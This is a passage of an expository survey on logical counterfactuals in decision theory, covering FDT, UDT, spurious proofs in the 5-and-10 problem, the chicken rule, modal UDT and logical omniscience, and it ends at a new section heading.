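Kocurek and Jerzak think that counterfactuals with logically impossible "if" clauses seem false only when a word has changed its meaning. They model this on a dispute over Pluto, in which someone might say that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be too. This is true if it concerns a broader use of the word "planet", but false if it concerns a Pluto with a different orbit, since moving Pluto would not move the others.

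They apply this to the Liar sentence, which asserts its own untruth. Suppose someone claims that the moon would consist of green cheese if this sentence were true and also not true. The claim seems false. On their account, we can hear this as false only by giving "and" and "not" the meanings they have in some non-classical logic. If the speaker insists on the classical meanings, the claim is hard to deny, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. So Williamson is right unless the meanings shift, in which case his opponents are.

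Changing what a word means does not by itself help an agent. In one of Kocurek and Jerzak's own examples, our children would be no healthier if pizza were a vegetable. Similarly, if "cooperate" were the word for defecting, every payoff would stay the same.

They also favour, more tentatively, the bolder idea that every impossible world is a possible world under an unusual description. To consider what would follow if water were hydrogen peroxide, a person imagines lakes full of hydrogen peroxide and calls it "water". Similarly, an agent could imagine a different program running in its place and call that program "A". Such a world would be consistent and have real payoffs, but the agent would have to decide which program to imagine.

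### Options that are open as far as the agent knows

Perhaps the only sense of "possible" that matters for choice is "possible as far as the agent knows". The agent's other options are possible in this sense until it finishes deciding, because it does not yet know what it will do. Vetter (2016), in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, argues that when counterpossibles are not trivial, we are reading them in this epistemic way. Demski and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they treat the agent's policy as a symbol whose value the agent has yet to learn.

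But ignorance keeps an option open without settling what it would lead to. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", even if they are unsure who did it. They can still reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've". An agent that is uncertain about its own action gets conditionals of the first kind, such as "if I pay, there are no termites". That conditional misleads the evidential agent in XOR blackmail.

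In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor describes a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. On this view, only the agent's actual actions and observations exist, and the alternatives exist only in its uncertainty. While deciding, the agent can use material conditionals, which are true whenever their "if" clause is false or their "then" clause is true.

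Once the agent knows that it took X, every material conditional that begins "if it took Y" is trivially true. Neither its later self nor an observer with more computing power can use these conditionals to tell whether X was a mistake. Taylor considers this relativism the view's main problem. An agent that becomes sure too early that it will take X can also infer that Y would be disastrous, and take X for that reason. Agents that search for proofs about their own actions have to guard against this.

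Demski replied to Taylor that conditional beliefs would suit nonrealism better than material conditionals, and in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he looks for rules of coherence among subjective counterfactuals instead of one correct procedure. A realist can object that some counterfactual beliefs clearly serve agents better than others, since twins who expect their moves to match get 2 each, while twins who take the other's move as fixed get 1. The nonrealist can accept this, because the comparison is between agents that really exist, but still needs a way for an agent to find the better beliefs before it acts.

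### Letting the code depend on the policy

One commenter on Taylor's post suggests a general method for constructing counterfactuals, which is to delete whatever implies that a statement is true before supposing that it is false. "A returns X" follows from A's code and the laws of arithmetic, so supposing it false requires deleting one or the other. Approaches that use impossible worlds drop the laws of arithmetic, but Taylor came to prefer dropping the code.

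Taylor imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A on the same observations, gets X, and wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. A logical counterfactual would require A to return Y. Taylor argues that a robot that took Y would have had a different policy, and since one program cannot implement two policies, it would have had different code, B. It would then have read B when it looked at its code, so the counterfactual does not require an impossible world.

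One drawback is that what the robot sees early on depends on what it would do later, whereas most models of agents let observations depend only on earlier actions. This is less of a problem for an updateless agent than for most, because it evaluates whole policies anyway. The counterfactual also requires changes from before the robot existed. Its programmers must have written B, so something must have led them to do that, and so on back to a different random event, different initial conditions or different laws of nature. Philosophers already face much the same problems with human choices in a deterministic universe.

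Demski's main objection is that the alternative worlds may differ too much from the real one. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, with $10 for going left and $5 for going right, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite all that experience. The most plausible worlds containing such a program might be very unlike the real one, and going right might pay $100 there. The agent would then go right for a reward that does not exist. Taylor replies that it is stranger still to imagine a program that maximises reward and goes right when left is obviously better. She concedes that her alternative worlds may be strange in a harmful way, and expects her approach to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory. After this exchange, Demski finds her approach more plausible but still expects it to fail on this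 problem.

Taylor also agrees that nothing singles out B, since many programs take Y where A takes X. Another commenter proposes the smallest possible edit, a program A′ that differs from A only by returning Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her idea, but warns that an environment could punish agents for containing such special cases.

Even the smallest edit does not determine what defecting earns in a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. If only this agent's code changes from A, which cooperates, to A′, which defects, the twin still runs A and cooperates, so defecting earns 3. If the change goes back to the programmers who wrote the code for both, the twin also runs A′, and defecting earns 1. Both worlds are consistent, so ruling out impossible worlds does not decide between them. The agent still needs a rule for which other programs change along with its own.

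## Counterfactuals as interventions on a graph of algorithms

Pearl's causal graphs provide a rule for working out what an action changes through physical causes, and causal decision theory can use this rule. Two closely related proposals, graphical UDT and functional decision theory (FDT), add algorithms to the graph, so that when the agent's program changes, other programs connected to it by arrows change too.

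### Pearl's intervention

A causal graph has a node for each variable, such as an action or a payoff, and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Each node also has a rule giving the probabilities of its values for every combination of values its direct causes can take. Pearl writes do(Act = a) for the intervention that cuts the arrows into the action's node and sets the node to a. If y stands for the values of the nodes downstream of the action and z for the values of all the others, the formula in Barnett amounts to this:

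```
P(y, z | do(Act = a))  =  P(z) × P(y | a, z)
```

P(z) is the same for every action, so choosing an action gives no evidence about its causes. Conditioning on the action would replace P(z) with P(z | a). Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent that can take $1 or $100 and is almost certain it will take the $1. It would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray reversed its choice, and it would then need a $1,000 check-up. An evidential agent reasons that if it takes the $100, a ray has hit it, so it takes the $1. An agent that intervenes does not change its tiny probability of a ray, so it takes the $100.

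In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a program A, the causal graph has no arrow between the moves, so setting one doesn't change the other, and the agent defects. But this graph doesn't account for the agent's beliefs. Barnett requires that a graph explain every correlation by causation or a common cause, and that the correlation disappear once one knows the common causes. An agent might know that both machines run A, and know their whole physical history, without having computed what A outputs. It is then unsure of both moves but certain that they match, and no physical cause remains to explain this correlation.

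### Intervening on an algorithm

The remedy is to add a node for A's output:

```
Causal graph:    agent's move → payoff ← twin's move

Logical graph:   A's output → agent's move → payoff
                 A's output → twin's move  → payoff
```

The agent now intervenes on A's output, so both moves change together. It compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. In graphical UDT, as Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the agent sets its algorithm's node to each available policy in turn, recomputes everything downstream, and follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

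Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT uses the same kind of graph. Let F(o) be the output of the agent's decision procedure on observation o. (In full, the procedure's inputs also include the agent's beliefs and its graph.) Then:

```
CDT:  choose the a that maximises  E[ u | do(Act = a), o occurs ]
FDT:  choose the a that maximises  E[ u | do(F(o) = a) ]
```

The new arrows represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no shared history. If both are pink, their colours are merely correlated, because painting one green would leave the other pink. Newcomb's predictor uses a model of the agent, so her prediction depends on F. A lesion that causes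 cancer computes nothing about the agent's choice, so an FDT agent smokes.

The formulas also treat observations differently. A causal agent updates on what it sees, whereas an FDT agent uses what it sees to decide which node to set. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the small box holds $1,000, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the large box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees both full, and would take both if the large one were empty. Setting F(full) to "one box" gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Setting it to "both" gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, because the predictor would probably have left the large box empty. So the agent leaves the $1,000.

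In this form FDT chooses one action at a time, like UDT 1.0. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, but they use the simpler one to explain the theory. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that FDT and CDT agree if nothing except the agent's own action depends on F.

### An opponent that copies 80% of the time

The graph can also represent an opponent that is not an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that makes the agent's move 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Its move has two arrows into it, one from A's output and one from a random variable X that determines whether it copies or reverses. Intervening on A's output leaves X alone, so the expected payoffs are:

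```
A cooperates:  0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
A defects:     0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4
```

The agent cooperates. If the opponent copies with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better whenever p is above 75%.

This calculation is easy because the problem description includes the graph. An agent that met this opponent in the world would have to discover for itself the arrow from A's output and the role of X.

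### Drawing the graph

Nobody has a general method for constructing a graph of algorithms from a description of the world. A detailed description would be in terms of molecules or transistors, and even a causal agent has to decide which of them make up its action. An agent that intervenes on algorithms must also separate each algorithm from the hardware running it and recognise the same algorithm elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it would recognise the algorithm if its opponent's code were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

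No program can decide in general whether two others always give the same output, and matching outputs would not be enough. A program that cooperates with everyone gives the same output as A whenever A cooperates, but it would not defect if A did. The agent needs to know whether the two programs reach their outputs in the same way, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. The essay *Logical Correlation* tries to measure how similarly two programs compute their outputs, so that an agent would still cooperate with a twin whose only difference is a slightly longer fingernail, but it describes its own formalisation as premature.

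Even if the agent could find every copy of A, it would still have to work out how a change in A's output affects programs that are not copies. For example, a predictor might run the first half of A's calculation and guess the rest. The guess depends on A's intermediate steps, which are upstream of A's output. Setting the output leaves those steps unchanged, so the prediction stays the same and the agent takes both boxes. The agent could intervene on the steps instead, but it would need to know which steps would have led to the other output. It is even less clear how to treat an opponent that reasons similarly to A but was written by programmers who never saw A.

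Pearl has methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lack of such a method for subjunctive dependence is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and that Pearl's framework may not be able to provide one. One difficulty is that A's output on a given input never varies. Suppose A always cooperates, and its opponent has cooperated in 80% of their games. The opponent might be the 80% copier, or it might cooperate 80% of the time whatever A does. Defecting would earn 1.4 against the copier but 2.6 against the other opponent, and the agent cannot tell from past games which one it faces.

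### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Besides the general difficulty of supposing a mathematical falsehood, he argues that doing so makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that its procedure does not give the supposed output, yet it assigns that output probability 1. This conflict doesn't appear in a small graph that leaves out the arithmetic that fixes A's output, but it returns when the agent's beliefs include that arithmetic. Demski replies that logical inductors have many of the virtues of probability without requiring certainty about everything that follows from known facts, but he concedes that they do not yet provide the counterfactuals FDT needs.

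Schwarz also asks what happens to the agent's choices in other decision problems when it supposes a different choice in this one. If those choices can change too, the agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

Schwarz's Procreation case raises a similar question about other agents. Someone knows that having a child would make her miserable and has reason to believe her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she prefers a miserable life to none. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells her to have the child, while a causal agent would not have one and would live better. A commenter objects that the father's existence did not depend on his choice in the same way, so the two choices must differ. Schwarz answers that she only needs reason to believe they were the same.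 In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the two choices share a node only if the procedures behind them had the same inputs, including beliefs. If the father's beliefs were slightly different, FDT has no rule for how much his choice would change with hers.

Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different function. They object that the predictor studied the agent's actual function, so the agent would also have to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the original problem. This objection seems right if the predictor already holds a copy of the agent's code. It is less convincing if she examines whichever agent turns up, because a different agent would have led her to a different prediction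 without any change in mathematics.

### Whether there is a fact about which algorithm is running

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) questions whether the arrows correspond to anything in the world. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not model the agent's reasoning and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would then seem to treat the match between prediction and choice as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although one-boxing was a main motivation for the theory.

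Demski, replying in the comments, is willing to take both boxes against some weak predictors. He also suggests that the dependence could be partial. If 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose, a Scot who read it might suppose that if she chose differently, those 10% would too. He agrees that existing models of FDT take both boxes more often than he would like, and treats fixing this as a requirement for a better account of logical counterfactuals.

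MacAskill adds that one could turn a lesion into a predictor by tiny steps, and that at some step FDT's recommendation would suddenly flip. Demski answers that every theory of expected utility has such thresholds, since a tiny change in value can reverse which option is best. The example of the 80% copier has such a threshold at 75%. But the strength of the dependence changes smoothly in that example, and nobody has defined a comparable scale from lesions to predictors.

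MacAskill's deeper objection concerns an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the calculators run different algorithms, but if it means "positive" there, they run the same one. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that which algorithm each runs depends on how someone chooses to read the symbols. The mathematical theory of computation doesn't settle the question because it leaves out how abstract computations relate to physical systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains.

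The reversed minus sign is a minor problem by itself. An agent only needs to know how another system's output varies with its own, even if the two run different algorithms. An opponent that always makes the opposite move depends on A as much as a copy does, and the graph correctly gives A 3 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The more serious problem is that most accounts of physical computation match physical states to computational ones, and there are many ways to match them. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with its choice.

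Demski accepts that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account. He thinks giving up FDT would not remove the problem, because he needs facts about which computations are running for other purposes, such as saying which organisms are suffering. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals may be partly subjective, like a Bayesian's prior. That would let an agent act on its own graph, but two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs and disagree about whether to cooperate.

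### A narrower class of counterfactuals

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They argue that an agent needs to evaluate only a narrow class of counterfactuals with impossible "if" clauses, such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's decision procedure had a different output. People do this reasonably well, since they can notice when someone is predicting them and consider how their choice bears on the prediction.

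This is a fair answer to another of MacAskill's worries, that a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might have no atoms in it, because an agent choosing between boxes doesn't need to imagine such a world. But the narrow class includes the predictor that runs half of A's calculation, as well as loosely similar opponents. People are good at such cases, which suggests that workable rules of thumb exist but doesn't show what they are.

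Soares and Fallenstein suggest a way to avoid the graph. The environment is an algorithm that contains the agent and computes the agent's payoff. If the agent could work out what "A outputs a" implies for any other algorithm, it could apply the same method to the whole environment and find the payoff without first finding copies of itself.

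## Counterfactuals as proofs about the agent's own output

An agent could use formal proof to work out what "A outputs a" implies for the environment. In proof-based UDT, which Soares and Fallenstein present as an alternative to the graph, the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) that a policy leads to an outcome. The agent treats the counterfactual "if the agent followed this policy, it would get this outcome" as a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" clause is false. This makes the theory simple to state but also causes most of its problems.

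### Searching from the best outcome down

The algorithm works with two programs. A is the agent and computes a policy. E is the environment, which contains A, perhaps in several places, and computes an outcome. There are finitely many policies and outcomes.

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy π:
        if PA proves "A() = π → E() = o":  return π
return the first policy on the list
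```

Soares and Fallenstein run this on retro-blackmail, their name for the earlier case in which a blackmailer holds a copy of the agent's original source code. In millions of dollars, the agent gets 0 if he never releases his virus, −100 if he does and the agent pays, and −150 if he does and the agent refuses. The policies are Pay and Refuse, and the search takes two steps:

1. It looks for a proof that Pay leads to 0. If A pays, the blackmailer's copy of A pays too, so he releases the virus and the agent does not get 0. There is no such proof.
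2. It looks for a proof that Refuse leads to 0. If A refuses, so does the copy, and the blackmailer never releases the virus. PA proves this, and the algorithm returns Refuse.

The search never reaches −100 or −150.

Nobody has to draw a graph or tell the algorithm where its copies are, because any proof that Refuse leads to 0 must establish that the blackmailer's copy gives the same output as A, even if the copy is in another programming language. Programs that merely happen to agree with A aren't treated as copies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PA proves that defecting against a program that always cooperates earns 3, because the opponent's move follows from its own code, and that defecting against an exact copy earns 1. Questions about which arrows to draw become questions about what PA can prove. Some of them are still hard, since PA may have no proof that two differently written programs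 agree.

If a sentence has no proof, an ordinary computer will search for one forever, so in retro-blackmail it would never get past step 1. The algorithm therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program eventually stops. The oracle can tell whether a proof exists by checking whether a program that searches for it stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they offer the algorithm as a definition of the best policy, not as something to run. Limiting the length of proofs would make the oracle unnecessary, but Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, objects that nothing in the environment's program determines what the limit should be.

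### Explosion

Anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). So once PA proves that A does not return π, it also proves "if A returns π, the outcome is o" for every o on the list.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the environment pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. The agent is a program called "always Low" that returns Low without computing anything. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it finds this proof first and selects Med as the program's best option. If it checks High first, it gives the right answer, but only because of the order. They wonder how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

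The algorithm does better when A is the algorithm itself, with access to its own code by quining. Suppose PA could prove that A does not return π. Then PA would also prove that π leads to the best outcome on the list, and the search would find this proof on its first pass through the policies. It would return either π or an earlier policy that also provably leads to the best outcome. If it returned π, PA would have proved something false. If it returned the earlier policy, the agent would really get the best outcome. So if PA proves only true statements, either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA cannot rule out any policy and every proof the search finds is a genuine implication.

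Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, and say it follows from PA's consistency. Strictly, it needs Benson-Tilsen's stronger assumption that PA proves nothing false. In either form, the agent is safe because PA cannot prove in advance what the agent will do.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Agents that search in other ways may lack this protection. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe U pays whatever the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent with this program:

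```
search for a long time for proofs of
    "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)",  with x and y from {0, 5, 10}
if a proof turns up with x > y:  return 5
otherwise:                       return 10
```

One would expect the agent to find no proof that favours the $5 bill, and to take the $10 by default. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". PA can reason as follows:

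1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. Then the agent, given enough time, finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. For an agent that takes the 5, "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is a true material conditional, and the agent makes it true by acting on it. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this conditional a spurious proof. Further thought doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the 10, so it never sees the payoff.

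Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, according to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Slepnev's example is an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and takes whatever action the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give this agent a spurious proof, which will pass the check because it is valid.

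### Which search orders are exposed

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent cheats slightly, because it takes 5 if it finds a proof and takes 10 only by default. Benson-Tilsen studies an agent that treats its actions alike. For each action, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that the action provably leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. It has a halting oracle, so it never misses a proof.

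Suppose that this agent tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, and that PA can see this in its code. Then PA proves each of these lines, in which A stands for the agent's output and U for the payoff:

```
1.  A = 5 → U = 5                                the universe's code
2.  the agent records 5 for the $5 bill          from 1, because it tests 5 first
3.  □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10)                         the agent takes only one bill
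4.  □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0)                 explosion
5.  □(A = 5) → it records 0 for the $10 bill     from 4, because it tests 0 first
6.  □(A = 5) → A = 5                             from 2 and 5
7.  A = 5                                        Löb's theorem
```

Lines 2 and 5 depend on the search order. An oracle tells the agent that a proof exists, but PA must also prove which proof the agent will act on. Without that restriction, PA could derive A = 10 in the same way, which would make PA inconsistent.

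Benson-Tilsen proves a theorem that gives the agent's action for any search order, and only the first payoff tested for each action matters. If ties go to the $10 bill, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 bill is below 5 and also below the first payoff it tests for the $5 bill:

| Tested first for the $5 bill | Tested first for the $10 bill | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
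| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| anything | 5 or 10 | $10 |

In the middle row the agent chooses correctly, but for a bad reason. PA proves that it won't take the $5, so the agent records 0 for the $5 bill by explosion. If ties went to the $5 bill instead, the same search order would make the agent take it.

Proof-based UDT searches through the outcomes from best to worst, so it starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. This is the only order that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs turn out to be.

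An agent could instead look at short proofs first. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it would then take the $10, because the genuine proofs are short in a universe this simple. But genuine proofs get longer as the universe becomes harder to analyse, while a spurious proof is mostly about the agent and hardly grows, so in a complicated enough universe the agent finds the spurious proof first.

Uncertainty about the situation often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested that the agent reason as if each of its copies had a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action would be impossible. Slepnev replied that this works only if all the copies act at random together. If they act at random independently, an accidental choice of one box in Newcomb's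 problem is no evidence about what the predictor's copy of the agent did, so taking one box looks like a mistake.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a different protection, which Slepnev built into his 2011 agent. Let S be a formal system such as PA:

```
1.  if S proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a:  return a
2.  for each action a:  find a u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u"
                        (give up if some action has no such u)
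3.  return the action with the highest u
```

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other to see who swerves. If S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it, which makes S wrong. If S proves only true statements, it can therefore never prove that the agent will not take an action, so the agent never carries out step 1.

Slepnev shows that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. From the universe's code alone, S proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and that taking both leads to $1,000. Suppose S also proved some other value, for example that taking one box leads to $42. S would then prove that the agent does not take one box. By step 1 the agent would take one box, so S would have proved something false. The agent therefore finds only the genuine values and takes one box. In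 general, if S proves that some action is the best one, the agent takes it.

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the chicken rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The obvious probabilistic version, in which the agent immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, may only make that probability infinitesimal. But playing chicken is hard to avoid for the agents Benson-Tilsen studies. Searching from the best payoff down has the same effect without a separate step, since the agent would immediately choose any action that PA ruled out. A commenter on Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* notes that agents with a halting oracle do not need an explicit chicken rule.

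### Modal UDT

Slepnev later restated the theory in provability logic, a simple formal language in which □ means "PA proves". The result is called modal UDT. Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explains how to translate a program that uses an oracle into this language. Take a universe that pays 10 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise, and an agent that takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so leads to 10. Let a mean "the agent takes action 1" and u mean "the universe pays 10". Then:

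```
u ↔ a              the universe's code
a ↔ □(a → u)       the agent's code
a ↔ □(a → a)       from the two lines above
```

PA proves "a → a", as it proves every tautology, so a is true and the agent gets 10.

In the second line, the agent's action depends on the universe only inside □, because the agent can prove things about the universe but cannot run it. The universe may run the agent without causing an infinite regress, since the agent does not run the universe in turn. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such definitions have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. An ordinary computer can decide whether the resulting formula is true, so it can work out what modal UDT does in a given problem, even though the agent itself would need an oracle.

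Modal UDT is optimal, in a qualified sense, on problems where PA can prove that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes and not on how it chose. For each such problem, adding some true axiom to PA lets modal UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. One such axiom is a table of what each action leads to. With the table, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It cannot prove that any action leads to a better outcome, because it would then take that action and get an outcome that no action gives.

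An axiom this specific gives the agent the answer. A less specific axiom also works, such as that PA is consistent, or that PA plus this consistency axiom is consistent, and so on up to a high enough level. But the level required depends on the problem, and the agent can't determine from the theory which level it needs.

No version of modal UDT is optimal on all of these problems. For any version, someone can design a problem that pays 5 for the action that version would take on this same problem and 10 for any other. The version gets 5, while a trivial program that always takes another action gets 10.

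It is debatable whether this is a failure. The trivial program shows that a different agent could do better. But if the algorithm itself had returned the other action, the problem would have computed that too and still paid 5, so the algorithm had no better option. The problem is also designed to be just too hard for one version of the algorithm to analyse, and a version with stronger axioms can do better.

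### Misleading proofs that are not spurious

The defence against spurious proofs does not ensure that the remaining proofs are good guides to action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. PA is consistent, so action 1 really pays 10. The agent, which reasons much like modal UDT, takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA can reason about it like this:

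1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, since nothing else would make the agent take it.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists. So PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it gets 10.
3. Action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that.
4. So PA is inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

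PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although a program that always took action 1 would get 10. The chicken rule doesn't help, because PA never proves that the agent avoids action 1. The agent fails because PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, and in this universe an inconsistency in PA would change the payoff.

The example is also evidence against a conjecture by Garrabrant connecting genuine counterfactuals with proof length. Commenters on Slepnev's 2011 post had suggested a similar test, rejecting a conditional if its shortest proof refutes its "if" clause. Slepnev answered that a malicious choice of formal system could make the wrong proofs longer.

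Adding the axiom that PA is consistent solves this particular problem, but the agent gets no sign that it needs the axiom. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls an agent and its universe "fully informative" if PA settles what each action leads to. It shows that in such cases modal UDT picks the action with the best of these outcomes, but concedes that this is a rather trivial kind of optimality. The universe that depends on PA's consistency is fully informative, so modal UDT counts as optimal there even though it takes 5 instead of 10.

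Escalating modal UDT is an attempt to avoid choosing the axioms in advance. Whenever a search fails, the agent switches to a stronger system by adding the axiom that the previous system is consistent. Later searches can then use the fact that earlier ones failed. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives counterexamples to two plausible ideas, that a predictor with still stronger axioms can always predict this agent and that the agent does well when such a predictor is present. In one environment the predictor cannot prove what the agent will do, and in another a program that always takes the same action earns more than the agent.

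Even correct proofs about every policy can leave the agent with a poor result. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is good at prediction, expects it to foresee whatever she writes, and writes 9. The agent can simulate her completely, so PA proves that she writes 9. Against a 9, writing 1 earns $1 and writing anything higher earns nothing, so the agent writes 1. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the player that can predict the other gets less.

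### Choices with no provable outcome

Suppose an agent can either take $1 or take a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. PA cannot prove how the coin will land, so it cannot prove that betting leads to $100 or that it leads to $0. The search finds only the proof that the safe option leads to $1, so proof-based UDT takes the $1, although the bet is worth $50 on average. Slepnev's agent gives up in step 2, as it does whenever an action has no provable payoff.

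A commenter suggested that the agent could count actions without provable payoffs as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then work, but was uncomfortable calling it optimal. He added that such actions often come up in games between players in different positions.

Games can have this effect even without randomness. If the other player also acts on the results of a proof search, its move may depend on the search finding nothing, and PA cannot prove that the search finds nothing. The agent may then be unable to prove what any of its own actions leads to. It avoids this problem in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma because it only has to prove that both copies make the same move. A commenter on Slepnev's post wrote that "we have no foothold at all" for games with unequal payoffs.

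The coin is easier to deal with than the other player. If the environment's program includes the odds, it can compute an average payoff, and PA can prove that betting is worth $50. But suppose the bet is on whether a distant digit of pi is even, and the agent has no oracle and too little time to calculate the digit. The environment's program then contains no odds, because the digit has only one value. The agent cannot find a proof about the bet, so it takes the $1 unless it has another way to assign a probability to the digit being even.

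## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

An agent that cannot calculate a distant digit of pi can still reason that about half of pi's digits are even, and value a bet on that digit accordingly. This breaks the rules of probability theory, although it seems sensible.

### Logical omniscience

One of those rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so the agent must be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent must be just as sure that it is false. The agent must therefore be certain whether the digit is a 7 even if it has never done the calculation, which is called the problem of logical omniscience.

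Bayes' theorem describes how to revise a probability after a new observation, so it does not help an agent that thinks for longer about pi without observing anything new.

The usual defence of the probability rules implies that every agent with limited computing time is irrational. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that an agent that breaks the rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it considers fair but that together are certain to lose. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookie who knows one logical fact that the agent doesn't can always construct such a set.

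The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker consistency condition for limited reasoners, one that does not require full consistency at any given moment. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking required an agent to respect an implication only once it knows of it. This rule gives the agent no guidance while it suspects a connection it cannot yet prove. Daniel Garber (1983) wanted to explain how a scientist can discover that a new theory accounts for old data. He treated "this theory implies that observation" as a basic sentence with its own probability, so the scientist can be unsure of it. She must still recognise every truth of propositional logic. In 2004 Haim Gaifman required consistency only within a limited set of sentences under consideration. The drawback is that a sentence's probability can depend on which other sentences are in the set.

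### A market in mathematical sentences

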